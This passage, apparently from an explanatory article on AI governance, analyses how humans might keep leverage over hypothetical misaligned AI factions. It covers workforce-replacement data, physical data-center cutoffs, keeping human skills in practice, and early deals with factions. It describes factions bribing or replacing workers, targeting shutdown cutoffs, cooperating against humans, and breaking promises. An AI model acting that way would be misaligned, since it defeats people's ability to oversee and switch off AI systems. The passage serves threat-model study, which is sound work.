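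Such figures would help only if people acted on the warning. They are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report some of them confidentially to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect trade secrets but could hide one company that was far ahead. Randomized trials comparing people with AI would be more informative but take much more work. A detailed map could also help a faction by showing it which workers to replace, bribe or guard. Cotra expects that even with good data, there will be a period when a few people still do scattered tasks and nobody is sure how replaceable they are.

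If humans kept some power to harm the AI factions, they would still have leverage after the factions no longer needed them, but only if that power grew as fast as the factions' output. Governments could keep up by requiring a physical cutoff, under human control, in every new data center. Hackers and the rival faction could target each cutoff, however, and the cutoffs together would give both factions a reason to cooperate against humans.

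People would also have to keep the skills to run their hospitals and power grids without the AI, or a threat to switch it off would not be believable. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop doing hands-on work could lose the detailed understanding they need to find errors. Keeping people in practice means paying them to do work that AI could do faster, and a company or country that did so would fall behind others that did not.

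Settling terms early, as Mohseni recommends, would let humans bargain while they had the most to offer and could still halt AI development. A faction with no rival would promise up to 39 percent of the prize five years before independence, and only 10 percent four years later. But if humans think there is only one chance in four that the faction will keep its word, the early promise is worth no more to them than a later 10 percent that they are certain to receive.

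An early deal would need an enforcer once humans could no longer enforce it themselves. Mohseni points out that the enforcer would be either another AI, whose concern for humans would then matter, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. The deal therefore depends on progress in alignment, the field whose failure would have produced misaligned factions. It would also tie humans to a faction before they knew much about its goals or its chances of winning, and give any faction left out a reason to attack while humans still mattered to its rival.
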